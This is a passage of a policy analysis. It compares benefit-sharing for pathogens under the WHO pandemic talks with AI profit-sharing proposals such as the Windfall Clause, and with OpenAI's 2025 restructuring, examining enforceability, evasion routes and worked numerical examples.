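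A lot of evidence supports them. Scientists put the genome of the Covid virus online on 11 January 2020, and by 13 January Moderna had settled the design of its vaccine without needing a sample from China. Thailand confirmed the first case outside China that same day, so a second government could supply the virus too. A pathogen that causes a pandemic will by definition turn up in many countries, unlike hoodia, which grows only in southern Africa, so the first country's control over it may last only days or weeks.

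Governments also make separate deals to share pathogens. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, 2026) criticises American health agreements that require African countries to share pathogens and data without concrete commitments on access to the resulting products. The countries get health funding in return. The United States left the WHO in January 2026, so American companies could obtain samples through a government outside the Pandemic Agreement.

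Scientists shared sequences on several platforms during recent Ebola and hantavirus outbreaks, some open and some restricted, according to Alexandra Finch of the Panel for a Global Public Health Convention. She thinks the hybrid model reflects this practice best, although she also wants enforceable benefit-sharing duties and identifiers for tracing how people use the data.

The main evidence on the other side is the flu framework, where the link between access and benefits has produced more than 100 contracts and $350 million. Flu companies also had alternatives, since they could build vaccine viruses from published sequences. But besides supplying samples, the WHO's network monitors flu all year, and its laboratories prepare and test viruses that grow well in factories. Flu vaccine makers need this help repeatedly. No comparable service exists for most other pathogens, and a company making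 its first vaccine against a new virus may not expect to need the WHO's laboratories again.

Signing before a pandemic probably helped too. Suppose a company expects to make 500 million doses in a pandemic, at a cost of $5 each, and sell them for $20. Without a contract it earns $7.5 billion. If a contract requires it to donate 50 million doses and sell another 50 million at cost, it earns $5.75 billion, which is $1.75 billion less. In a quiet year, with a 2 percent chance of a pandemic and a 10 percent chance that this company will have a successful vaccine, the expected cost of the contract is only $3.5 million. Access to a good laboratory network could easily be worth that much. Once a pandemic has started and the company has a successful vaccine, signing would cost it the full $1.75 billion, which is more than access to a sequence already on the internet is worth.

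Judging by these invented figures, the PABS system could attract companies if they sign well before an emergency and get something useful every year. Some negotiators have reached a similar view. Delegates who think access is too weak an incentive have heard suggestions that companies be offered legal certainty, research funding, help with clinical trials and possibly advantages in public purchasing. Most of these would be harder for a company to get elsewhere than a pathogen sequence.

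### Checking at the point of sale

KEI's *IGWG 7* (2026) proposes a two-paragraph annex under which each government would require any manufacturer that wants to register or sell a pandemic product in its territory to show a binding agreement with the WHO on access to such products. Manufacturers couldn't avoid the requirement by developing a product without a PABS sample or sequence, but it would cover only products for the pathogen in question.

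The enforcement point would move from the laboratory to the medicines regulator. The regulator would need to check only that the contract exists, without tracing anything, which is a much simpler job than the Nagoya Protocol gives its checkpoints. This arrangement would also let scientists share data freely. Love thinks linking benefits to access hinders the collaboration that produces vaccines quickly.

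The company in the example gives up 23 percent of its profit by signing. If it refuses, it loses every market that applies the rule. It should sign if those markets bring in more than 23 percent of its profit. The EU and a few other large economies might reach that threshold even without the United States. The threshold would be higher for a company with thin margins, since donated doses cost money to make.

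This calculation is weaker early in a pandemic, when there aren't enough doses for everyone and a company that can't sell in Europe could sell the same doses elsewhere. It would lose little by refusing until supply caught up with demand, and by then the WHO's share would be far less valuable.

Governments would also have to be willing to carry out the threat. If a company had the only working vaccine but hadn't signed with the WHO, the regulator would be supposed to keep the vaccine off the market even while thousands of people were dying each week. Very few governments would deny their own citizens a vaccine to secure doses for other countries, and the company would know it. This is the same time inconsistency as in Kydland and Prescott's patent example.

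KEI's wording makes this harder to avoid because the duty covers only products for the specific pathogen, and a company might not apply to register one until the pandemic is under way. To help with this, governments could ask for the contract when they fund research or approve a clinical trial. The company still needs something from them at that point, and refusing it wouldn't take a finished vaccine away from anyone. Governments could also let a company that hasn't signed sell its product, but fine it for every dose it owes the WHO. Regulators would find a fine easier to impose than a ban, but it would have to exceed what the company saves by not supplying the doses, as the example in the first section showed.

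### Why poorer countries want to keep the link

At the November session, Pakistan's delegate responded to the argument about alternative sources: "Availability somewhere is not the same as timely, lawful, transparent, and traceable access" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). The point has some merit, since a large drug company has lawyers and shareholders and may well pay to avoid a dispute over its right to use a virus. Early, well-documented samples also help companies make tests and check that a vaccine works against new variants. But a company would probably pay only a modest fee for these advantages, and the contribution sought under Article 12 is a fifth of its production.

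A better reply is that the link also puts pressure on governments. Rich countries want poorer ones to report dangerous pathogens quickly, and some have proposed a deadline of 24 hours after identification. In *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Third World Network, 2026), Ramakrishnan quotes a delegate from a developing country who says that as long as developed countries object to access contracts and early benefits, "we will not be able to take obligations" to share samples and sequences.

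KEI's plan needs those same rich governments to pass laws that impose a real cost on their own drug companies, and it isn't obvious why they would unless they get something in return. The promise to share pathogens is the main thing developing countries can offer. If they made it unconditionally, they would be relying on the EU, Japan and others to legislate out of goodwill, and COVAX is a discouraging precedent. Indonesia, which now speaks for the Group for Equity, said in November that no country wants its pandemic response "to depend on charity".

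Munoz Tellez and Syam (2026), in *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System*, also argue that because Article 12 of the treaty puts sharing pathogens and sharing benefits "on an equal footing", the annex can't oblige states to share while leaving companies free to opt in. This is a strong objection to a voluntary system, but a weaker one to KEI's proposal, under which a company would have to sign to sell its product.

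The two approaches are easier to combine than the debate suggests. Developing countries could make their duty to share pathogens conditional on other governments passing a rule on market authorisation. A country that later repealed its rule would risk losing quick access to samples. Researchers would get the data without signing away future products. The objection in Love's summary is to relying "exclusively" on proof that a company used a particular sample, which leaves room for access contracts as well.

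Such a threat would also be hard to carry out. A country that withholds samples of a dangerous virus endangers its own people as well as others, and the virus may soon cross the border anyway. Indonesia could hold out in 2007 partly because H5N1 wasn't spreading easily between people. If the virus had been spreading faster, Indonesia would have had much less time to bargain.

Governments also disagree about smaller emergencies, which are far more common than pandemics. Ebola, for example, can devastate a region without becoming a pandemic. In the talks before the July session, delegates supported a minimum share of production for international emergencies short of a pandemic, but few wanted a single fixed percentage. According to Ramakrishnan, some developed countries want access to pathogens that could cause such emergencies without committing to provide products during them. Under that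 arrangement, a country could hand over its virus during an outbreak and have no claim on the vaccine unless the outbreak became a pandemic.

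## The Windfall Clause: a contract to give away extreme AI profits

Flu vaccine makers promised the WHO a share of their output before anyone knew when the next pandemic would come. Under the Windfall Clause, AI developers would likewise sign a contract while enormous profits are still a remote possibility, and would have to give part of them away if they arrived. Nick Bostrom had suggested something similar in 2014. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, developed the idea into a full proposal with a payment formula and a legal argument. They worked at the University of Oxford, and OpenAI was one of their funders.

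### How much a firm would owe

The payment depends on a firm's profit relative to gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. Profit here means income before income tax, added up across the whole corporate group. The formula uses brackets like those of an income tax, so a higher rate applies only to the profit inside that bracket. O'Keefe and colleagues offer these rates as an illustration:

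| Annual profit as a share of GWP | In dollars, if GWP is $100 trillion | Share of the profit in this bracket that the firm gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $100 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $100 billion to $1 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1 trillion to $10 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $10 trillion | 50% |

If x is the firm's profit as a percentage of GWP, the payment, also as a percentage of GWP, is:

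- 0 for x up to 0.1
- 0.01(x − 0.1) for x between 0.1 and 1
- 0.009 + 0.2(x − 1) for x between 1 and 10
- 1.809 + 0.5(x − 10) for x above 10

For three levels of profit, again with GWP at $100 trillion, this gives:

| Profit as a share of GWP | Profit | Payment | Payment as a share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $500 billion | $4 billion | 0.8% |
| 2% | $2 trillion | $209 billion | 10.5% |
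| 12% | $12 trillion | $2.81 trillion | 23.4% |

World output is now somewhat above $100 trillion. At $120 trillion, the payments would be a fifth larger, or about $5 billion, $251 billion and $3.4 trillion. Even $209 billion is roughly 600 times what flu companies have paid the WHO since 2012.

O'Keefe and colleagues tie the payment to gross world product (GWP) because a trillion dollars would mean less in a much larger economy. The payment rises smoothly, and a firm always keeps at least half of any extra dollar, so it never gains by holding its profit down. In 2018, only Saudi Aramco earned enough to reach the second bracket. Apple's profit was about 0.06 percent of GWP. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that would have reached the third bracket.

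The 1 percent rate is close to what large American companies already give to charity. It would let both sides practise while the sums are small, and a firm that had paid for years would struggle to argue in court that it never meant the contract to be binding. But those payments would show little about the firm's willingness to pay once the rate jumps to 20 percent.

### Why directors may sign

The directors of an American company could lawfully promise away $209 billion, even though they have to act in the company's interests. O'Keefe and colleagues concentrate on Delaware, where many of the largest American companies are incorporated. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware's courts give directors wide freedom over spending, including donations that bring the company only goodwill.

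Courts also require a donation to be reasonable. They take guidance from the federal tax code, which lets a company deduct gifts of up to 10 percent of its taxable income. In *Sullivan v. Hammer*, a Delaware court accepted a gift to a museum that one side valued at 7 percent of the company's net income and the other at 15 to 17 percent. By these standards, a court might accept a payment of 10.5 percent but reject one of 23.4 percent.

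But O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by what it was worth when the directors made it. They compare it with the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors had recently valued the company at $100 million. He later made more than $5.3 billion from them, which would have been absurd pay for running a company of that size. The comparison supports their point about timing, but it is weaker on what the company gets in return, because options reward an executive for making the company more valuable, while a Windfall Clause earns the company goodwill with staff, customers and governments.

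*The Windfall Clause* estimates the cost to a hypothetical firm that, in 2019, has a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. If it did, it would owe about $488 billion a year. Discounting at 10 percent a year, the paper puts the expected cost at $649 million, about 60 percent more than the biggest American corporate donor gave in 2015. The paper multiplies by 0.9 for each year of delay. Dividing by 1.1, the usual way to discount at 10 percent, gives about $1.1 billion, which a large technology company could also afford.

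The estimate depends heavily on how likely the windfall is and when it would arrive. If the firm had a 10 percent chance of earning the same profits in ten years, the expected cost would be about $207 billion, which no board could present as an ordinary donation. The legal argument therefore works best for firms that are unlikely ever to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a firm should become less willing to sign as its chance of a windfall rises. A voluntary clause could easily end up without the large firms it was designed for, as the Cali Fund did.

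### What makes it a contract, and with whom

The firm would sign with a "distributor", an organisation that spends the money or passes it on. O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three possibilities: a fund whose expert managers make grants to whatever improves welfare most per dollar, a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary, and a group of teams that use AI to pursue the UN's development goals. In each case an identifiable organisation has standing to sue, which nobody has under OpenAI's charter.

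American courts generally enforce a promise only if the other side gives something in return, which lawyers call consideration. If the distributor agreed to publicise the firm's generosity and set up charitable programmes, the clause would be an ordinary contract. Many American courts treat a promise to a charity as binding even without consideration. Courts in California and New York also require evidence that someone acted because of the promise, which a distributor could probably provide if it had hired staff to prepare for the money.

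Shareholders might sue to stop the payments once they saw the size of the bill. O'Keefe and colleagues think they would usually be too late, because Delaware generally gives shareholders three years from the day the company enters into a contract to challenge it. Each later payment is a debt the company owes. Courts are also reluctant to cancel the contract rights of an innocent outsider. This protects an early clause well against shareholders, but it doesn't stop the company itself from refusing to pay.

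### What a court could do about a breach

Suppose a firm earns $2 trillion, owes $209 billion and pays nothing. A court can calculate the debt from the firm's accounts, but ordering the firm to pay only that debt is a weak deterrent. If the firm has a 40 percent chance of losing in court, refusing to pay has an expected cost of $84 billion plus legal fees. Lawyers call a breach that costs less than fulfilling the contract an "efficient breach".

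A breach before the profits arrive is harder to deal with. If a firm sold its most promising model to a company that had not signed the clause, the court would have to value profits that nobody had earned yet, because damages are supposed to put the distributor where it would have been if the firm had kept the contract. English judges can award money for a lost chance, but not for one they regard as remote speculation. The distributor would have to persuade them that an unfinished AI system had a real prospect of earning more than 1 percent of the world's output. The firm would hold most of the evidence and have a strong reason to play down its technology.

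The directors could lawfully promise so much because a windfall was extremely unlikely. In a lawsuit over an early breach, the firm's lawyers could also use that reasoning to argue that the distributor had lost almost nothing.

The distributor could instead ask for specific performance, a court order that the firm do what the contract says. English courts grant this at their discretion and tend to refuse when money would be an adequate remedy, which is easy to argue when the promise is to pay money. They also won't order it if the other side gave nothing for the promise, or if the order would force the firm to break a contract with a buyer who acted in good faith. A firm could therefore put its model out of the distributor's reach by selling it to such a buyer.

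Better drafting would help somewhat. The contract could send disputes about the value of an unfinished system to a panel of experts, although the firm would want sceptics on the panel. It could state that both sides regard a windfall as a realistic possibility, but a court might treat that statement as a disguised penalty, and it would undercut the directors' case for signing. The firm could promise a special class of shares instead of cash, because courts are more willing to order someone to hand over something money can't replace.

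*England & Wales & Windfalls*, a long online analysis of the clause under English law, describes the available remedies as "totally inadequate to prevent a determined Developer from breaking its promises". Its author was a law student who shelved the project in 2023 and asked practising lawyers to check the work, so the details need some caution. But ordinary damages give a firm little reason to pay before a court orders it to, and that basic difficulty doesn't depend on fine points of English law.

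### England as a place to sign

English law matters because Google DeepMind is legally based in England and because companies around the world often choose English law for their contracts. On several points it is more favorable to the clause than Delaware law. English judges rarely overrule directors who honestly believe they are helping the company. A firm can also sign a deed, a formal document that binds it even if it gets nothing in return.

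A larger worry is that English courts have traditionally disliked duties to perform contracts in good faith, and tend to interpret them narrowly even when the parties write them down. American contract law adds such a duty to contracts, which would catch some attempts to defeat the clause on a technicality. *England & Wales & Windfalls* recommends that the contract explain its purpose at the start, include both general and specific duties of good faith, and separately ban the most likely ways of evading the clause. It also suggests that English developers look for a more helpful foreign law to govern the contract.

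If several AI companies signed the clause and loudly encouraged others to join, the British competition regulator could conceivably treat this as coordination between rivals. The contracts would then be void, and the companies could be fined up to 10 percent of their worldwide turnover. This seems unlikely, though a successful developer might gladly pay a single fine to end a yearly obligation. The recommended precaution is for signatories not to publicise the clause too much, but good publicity is one of the main benefits of signing.

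### A firm that can outlast its opponents

A firm that owes money under the third bracket would be richer than any company in history, and it might have AI systems that do legal work better than people. Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, has objected that such a firm could outlast its opponents in court. O'Keefe and colleagues share this worry and also list bribery and threats against judges, witnesses and lawmakers among the tactics the firm might try. Their remedies include choosing courts with a strong record of enforcement, making the firm pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the firm in the case.

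The objection is serious, but a poor claimant with a very valuable claim can usually find backers. An investor who paid the distributor's lawyers in return for 1 percent of a $209 billion award would receive about $2 billion. Governments would also have a reason to help if their citizens expected to benefit, and they would probably be richer in an economy that produced such profits. Outside backing works much better if the contract gives the claim to one distributor than if it leaves billions of individuals to sue for a few dollars each.

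Money and lawyers help less if the firm can ignore a judgment or get the law changed. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that no contract can guarantee the rule of law survives. The clause would be most reliable if the windfall is large but the firm still needs courts, banks and customers in countries that enforce judgments.

### Ways round the clause

A firm could also reduce what it owes without openly breaking the contract. The main routes and the drafting that answers them are:

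| Way round | Drafting answer |
|---|---|
| Book the profit in a subsidiary or sister company | Bind the parent company and count the whole group's profits, wherever it earns them |
| Pay the profit out as dividends first | Define profit as profit before any payment to shareholders |
| Reinvest everything | Set rules for which spending reduces profit, or use the company's market value as the contribution base |
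| Sell or transfer the models | Count the sale price as profit, require notice before any transfer, and add a duty of good faith |

Avoidance through dividends is the easiest kind to prevent. A Delaware company can pay dividends only out of its surplus, which is calculated after deducting what it owes, so obligations under a binding clause should come before dividends. An English company can pay dividends only out of profits, so it could not pay them without having made profits that count under the clause.

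Counting the whole group's profit stops a firm from hiding profit in a subsidiary, but it might not stop the firm from splitting up. One company with a profit of 2 percent of GWP owes $209 billion, while two separate companies with 1 percent each owe a total of $18 billion. If the parent gave its shareholders stock in the second company, they would own the same business as before and save $191 billion a year. To prevent this, the contract would have to bind any company that splits off and keep adding the two companies' profits together for many years, even after the companies have different owners.

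Reinvestment is probably the hardest way of avoiding payment to prevent, because a company can have honest reasons for it. Salaries and most research costs reduce profit in the year a company spends the money. A firm on course to earn $2 trillion could spend half of it on training its next model and cut its payment from $209 billion to $9 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues want firms to be able to reinvest sensibly, but they leave the accounting rules for later work. They think basing payments on market value instead of profit is promising, since managers can't easily lower it without angering shareholders. However, a company could then owe money in a year when it made a loss.

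They argue that a firm would gain nothing by selling its models, because it would want at least what they were worth and the price would count as profit under the clause. This makes sense for a cash sale at full value. But a buyer could pay in its own shares, which could go straight to the seller's shareholders. They would still profit from the models, while the clause would stay with a company that no longer owned them. *England & Wales & Windfalls* suggests requiring the firm to give notice before it exchanges its technology for shares, so that the distributor has time to ask a court to block the deal. Notice would help little if the firm sold a model before anyone realised how valuable it would become.

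### Would rivals sign, and would they stay?

A firm that signs alone might find it harder to raise money, because investors could expect higher returns from a rival that hasn't signed. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, avoid this problem by assuming that the clause binds nobody until every competitor has joined. They then ask whether firms would want to join, and whether sharing the windfall would make them more careful about safety.

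They start from a model of an AI race that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. It works as follows:

- Each firm has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1.
- The firm with the highest c − s wins, so being careful slows a firm down.
- The chance of a disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level, and a disaster leaves every firm with nothing.
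- If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e. The number e, called enmity, measures how much a firm minds a rival winning. At e = 1, it minds as much as it would mind a disaster.

If everyone knows each other's capabilities, a leader ahead by Δ chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where e is the level of enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.4, which means a 60 percent chance of disaster. It would prefer to be safer, but then its rival could overtake it.

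Under a Windfall Clause, the winner gives away a share τ of the prize. Firms still get some satisfaction from the good causes, so a donated dollar is worth 1 − d of a dollar they keep. Winning now matters less, and e shrinks to

e(1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

Suppose firms give away 75 percent and value a donated dollar at 60 cents, so d is 0.4. Enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.18, and a lead of 0.2 becomes enough for the leader to be completely safe. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.7, and its rival's rises from 0.2 to 0.575. Both gain because avoiding a disaster is worth more to them than the money they give up.

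In the paper's standard case of two firms, with e at 0.5 and μ at 2, firms that don't yet know their capabilities would agree to give away the entire prize if they valued a donated dollar at about 60 cents or more. Firms are easier to persuade under the same conditions that make the race most dangerous, which are more competitors, closer capabilities, and a stronger aversion to losing.

Bova and colleagues conclude that firms would rarely want to withdraw once they learned who was ahead, because they could usually find some clause that everyone preferred to none. But the leader might still want to drop the clause it had already signed. In the standard case, if d is 0.4 and the clause gives everything away, the leader gets 0.6. Without the clause it would get Δ/0.5, where Δ is its lead, and this is more than 0.6 whenever Δ exceeds 0.3. With capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2, that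 happens in about 72 percent of races. In 56 percent, the lead is so large that the leader would be completely safe without a clause, so any clause would only cost it money.

Under the model's equations, then, the front-runner would often want to leave, and only the contract would stop it. The model also does not test whether the winner pays afterwards, which Bova and colleagues recognise as the largest worry about the clause's credibility. Once the race is over, the clause has already had its effect on safety, so the winner has the same reason to default as the government in Kydland and Prescott's patent example.

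A large effect also requires giving away much more than O'Keefe and colleagues propose. Their brackets would take about a tenth of a profit equal to 2 percent of GWP. If τ is 10 percent in the example with a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety rises only from 40 to 43 percent. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which uses a different model, splitting the prize equally between rivals also removes the incentive to deploy AGI too early. A Windfall Clause with the 2020 brackets would share far less than half, and the money would go to good causes instead of to the losing firm. These models make a reasonable case that sharing the prize could make a race safer, but they give little support to the idea that this clause would.

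### Since 2020

No AI developer appears to have signed a Windfall Clause. O'Keefe and colleagues pointed to OpenAI's cap on its investors' profits as a precedent, but OpenAI set that cap in its own company structure, not in a contract with an outside distributor. Jason, a product manager who recently tried to revive the clause in *The Intelligence Dividend*, says it has "mostly sat on the shelf". If signing helped recruitment and reputation as much as the proposal suggests, one of the leading developers would probably have signed by now. O'Keefe and colleagues warned that signing would become harder as the prospect of a windfall became clearer, and this seems the most likely reason that no developer has signed.

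Interest has since moved towards governments. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, backed the Windfall Trust, a project to design a fund that would belong to all of humanity. AI companies would pay into it if one of them earned, for instance, 1 percent of world GDP. The trust would have been well suited to distribute money paid under the clause. But Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* presents policies for governments facing AI-driven job losses and offers to help countries plan for them. Senator Kelly's office has proposed an industry-funded AI Horizon Fund to support American workers and infrastructure.

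O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues never claimed that the clause was better than a tax. *The Windfall Clause* (2019), a shorter version of their proposal, says that taxation "might be overall preferable". A tax would bind firms that don't want to sign, and a government has far stronger means of collecting money than a charity does. The clause's advantages were that it needed only a few willing firms and could pay people in any country.

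The first advantage has not led any company to sign the clause. The second still matters, because governments tend to spend tax revenue at home. In 2026, Windfall Trust's *Brief #12* reviewed plans by Senator Bernie Sanders and President Trump for the American government to take shares in AI companies. Both plans could give American citizens part of the windfall, but the brief notes that they raise questions about inequality between countries. A farmer in Malawi, who could have been an equal beneficiary under the clause, would have no claim on a fund for Americans.

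## OpenAI and Anthropic: sharing promises written into company structure

OpenAI's company structure once included something similar to a Windfall Clause. From 2019 its investors could earn only a limited return, and everything above the limit belonged to a nonprofit. In 2025 OpenAI replaced this arrangement with a block of ordinary shares for the nonprofit. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, never promised the public a share of its profits. It gave a trust the power to choose directors, and its founders have pledged to give away most of their wealth.

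### The cap on investors' returns

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit with no shareholders to pay. Donations did not cover the cost of training large models, so in 2019 it set up a company that the nonprofit controlled and that could take investment. OpenAI announced that year that it would cap the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and that it expected to set lower caps for later investors. Someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. Any profit beyond the caps would go to the nonprofit, and OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, it would produce "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff.

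This promise was much more definite than the one in OpenAI's charter. It had a recipient, a trigger and a contribution base, and investors accepted the limit when they bought in, so they had little reason to object later. But OpenAI never published the caps for later investors. The Information, a technology news site, reported in 2023 that the caps would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. At that rate, a limit of $1 billion would grow to more than $6 billion in ten years.

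The nonprofit also controlled the company that would owe it the money. If the company wanted to change the terms, the same people had to defend the nonprofit's claim and keep investors happy. In December 2024, long before any investor had reached a cap, they proposed giving up the claim.

### Shares and a warrant instead

Under the 2024 plan, the nonprofit would have lost control of the company and been left to run charitable projects in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a group of critics that includes former OpenAI staff, notes that press reports valued the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion. That was 9 to 19 percent of the company, depending on the valuation used.

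In February 2025 a group led by Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor who now runs a rival AI company, offered to buy the nonprofit's assets for a reported $97.4 billion. The letter of intent from Musk's lawyer (Toberoff, 2025) covered all the assets, including control of the company, so the offer isn't directly comparable to the $30 billion. OpenAI's board refused the offer, but it must have made the $30 billion harder to defend, even though a competitor's offer isn't an appraisal.

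OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control after all, though it would still remove the caps. It completed the restructuring on 28 October. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, got 26 percent of the company, worth about $130 billion, while Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and staff and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. All of them own the same kind of stock, with no limit on what it can earn.

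The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to buy more shares later at a set price. The Foundation gets these shares only if the share price has risen more than tenfold when the warrant expires after 15 years, and it gets more of them the higher the price is above that level.

The nonprofit lost authority as well as money. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI no longer reserves AGI for the nonprofit to govern, and that Microsoft's licence no longer excludes AGI.

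### Who speaks for humanity

OpenAI was meant to benefit everyone, but American charity law gives ordinary members of the public no general right to sue a charity that neglects them. Instead, the state attorney general can sue on their behalf. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, represents "all of humanity" in this case. Someone in Malawi who thinks OpenAI gave up too much must therefore rely on officials elected by voters in Delaware and California.

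OpenAI's new legal form doesn't help the farmer either. OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. But under Delaware law only shareholders can enforce that balance, and in a private company they must hold at least 2 percent of the shares, or about $17 billion of stock at OpenAI's $852 billion valuation.

The two attorneys general did have real bargaining power, because they could have asked a court to stop the restructuring. Kathy Jennings of Delaware opened her review in October 2024 and worked with Rob Bonta of California. The signed agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) and Delaware's list of conditions secured the following:

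- **Control.** The Foundation holds a special class of stock, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them.
- **Safety.** On safety and security, directors may consider only the mission, and a committee of the Foundation can halt the release of a model.
- **Free help.** The company must give the Foundation reasonable access to its models, research and staff without charge. If they disagree about how much, the Foundation's board decides.
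- **Notice.** The Foundation must give California 21 days' warning before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a cut in its own powers.
- **A court.** The San Francisco Superior Court hears disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

A named authority has standing to enforce these obligations, but almost all of them concern control and safety. California's agreement sets no minimum for grants and does not require the Foundation to keep its shares. The rule that directors may consider only the mission applies to safety and security, not to how much of the profit to share. Delaware did require the company to use the principles in OpenAI's charter, which include a promise of broadly distributed benefits. The attorney general can now enforce that promise, which no one could before, but would have to persuade a court that the company had broken such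 a vague commitment.

California accepted the deal partly on OpenAI's assurance that it was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. Aguilar and Bracy (2026) object in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* that no independent appraiser confirmed this. They belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of charities, unions and philanthropic groups. Their objection seems too strong, because Delaware hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the transaction. But Delaware's announcement contains no valuation, so outsiders have to trust that the exchange was fair.

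The Foundation's control also depends on people who sit on both boards. When the deal closed, seven of its eight directors were also directors of the company, and the eighth, who chaired the safety committee, attended the company's board meetings without a vote. OpenAI agreed to move one more director off the company's board within a year. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the control was "illusory" because the nonprofit had never been seen to impose its values on the company. That goes a bit far, since the nonprofit's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. But he returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

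Other shareholders can also remove directors, by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. They could remove a director who pressed hard for the mission, and the Foundation could then appoint someone similar.

### Musk, former staff and charities

Musk could sue, though the public could not, because he had given OpenAI money and said it had broken the terms of his donation. He sued in 2024, and by early 2026 he was seeking $134 billion. Tabios (2026) reports in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* that a jury rejected the suit in May 2026, and puts the claim at $150 billion. Musk was also an awkward representative for the beneficiaries, because as a competitor he would have gained from anything that held OpenAI back.

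Twelve former employees filed a brief in Musk's case arguing that the nonprofit's control was central to OpenAI's mission, and others signed Not For Private Gain's open letters to the attorneys general. None of them could force a decision, but the final deal addressed several of their demands. Not For Private Gain calls the deal a substantial improvement on the 2024 plan but still thinks it contradicts OpenAI's charitable purpose.

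The charities in EyesOnOpenAI also lobbied the attorneys general. OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits, including some in the coalition, for their internal communications, looking for ties to Musk. OpenAI had a lawsuit to defend, but a small charity that has to hire lawyers after criticising a company may well criticise it less in future. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that critics saw the subpoenas as intimidation. One coalition member received a $450,000 grant from the Foundation and said it would keep campaigning.

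Aguilar and Bracy say California's attorney general confirmed to them in 2026 that his office was still investigating OpenAI. They think a court or regulator could still order the company to transfer more equity.

### The two promises in numbers

Comparing the old claim with the new one requires some guesswork, because OpenAI never disclosed the caps in force in 2025 or the number of shares the warrant covers. The financial data firm PitchBook (2026) warns that even investors can't model the warrant's effect without that number.

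For the old structure, let V be the total that the company's owners will eventually receive, and let C be the most that everyone other than the nonprofit could receive. The nonprofit also had about 2 percent of the ordinary equity, according to 2023 reports. So it would get about 2 percent of V until the others reached their caps, and V − C after that.

Fortune reported in January 2023 that Microsoft's profit would be capped at $92 billion and other investors' profit at $150 billion. Adding a little for Microsoft's original investment and for later investors brings C to perhaps $300 billion. If all the caps rose by 20 percent a year, though, C would pass $3 trillion in about 13 years. The table uses both $300 billion and $3 trillion.

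The main uncertainty for the new structure is dilution, which happens when a company issues new shares and each existing share becomes a smaller part of the whole. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment that valued the company at $730 billion before the money arrived. By June its value was $852 billion. If the Foundation bought none of the new shares, its stake fell from 26 to about 22 percent (26 × 730/852). The stake would shrink further if OpenAI issued shares to staff, to investors in a stock market listing and perhaps to the US government, which it has already offered some. The table assumes the Foundation holds 20 percent if OpenAI is worth $1 trillion and 15 percent if it is worth $10 trillion.

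| Value of the company | Old claim, C = $300 billion | Old claim, C = $3 trillion | Foundation's shares and warrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $700 billion | $20 billion | $200 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.7 trillion | $7 trillion | About $1.6 trillion |

At $1 trillion, the new shares are worth more than the old claim if the caps added up to more than $800 billion. At $10 trillion, they are worth more only if the caps added up to more than about $8.4 trillion, which seems unlikely. The old promise was most generous at very high values, the case OpenAI was founded to prepare for.

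The warrant was supposed to make up for some of this, but it adds little in the table. The company was worth about $500 billion when the deal closed, so a tenfold rise in the share price would make it worth $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same. If dilution takes the Foundation from 26 to 15 percent, there are 1.73 times as many shares, and the company has to be worth about $8.7 trillion before the warrant pays anything.

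The table assumes that the warrant covers a tenth of the shares that existed at closing, which makes it worth roughly $80 billion at a company value of $10 trillion. The one clue to its real size is the Foundation's tax filing for 2025, which lists rights to $26.8 billion of OpenAI shares separately from its ordinary equity. If those rights are the warrant, a standard option-pricing formula suggests that it covers between 7 and 23 percent of the company, depending on the shares' expected volatility. Even at 23 percent, the warrant would be worth less than $200 billion at the same company value.

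Not For Private Gain raises a different concern, that the warrant's 15-year deadline gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed over caution. By OpenAI's description, only the price at the end of the 15 years matters, so the Foundation gains nothing if the price peaks early. But it would gain if AGI arrived in year 14 instead of year 16.

### Was the exchange a good one?

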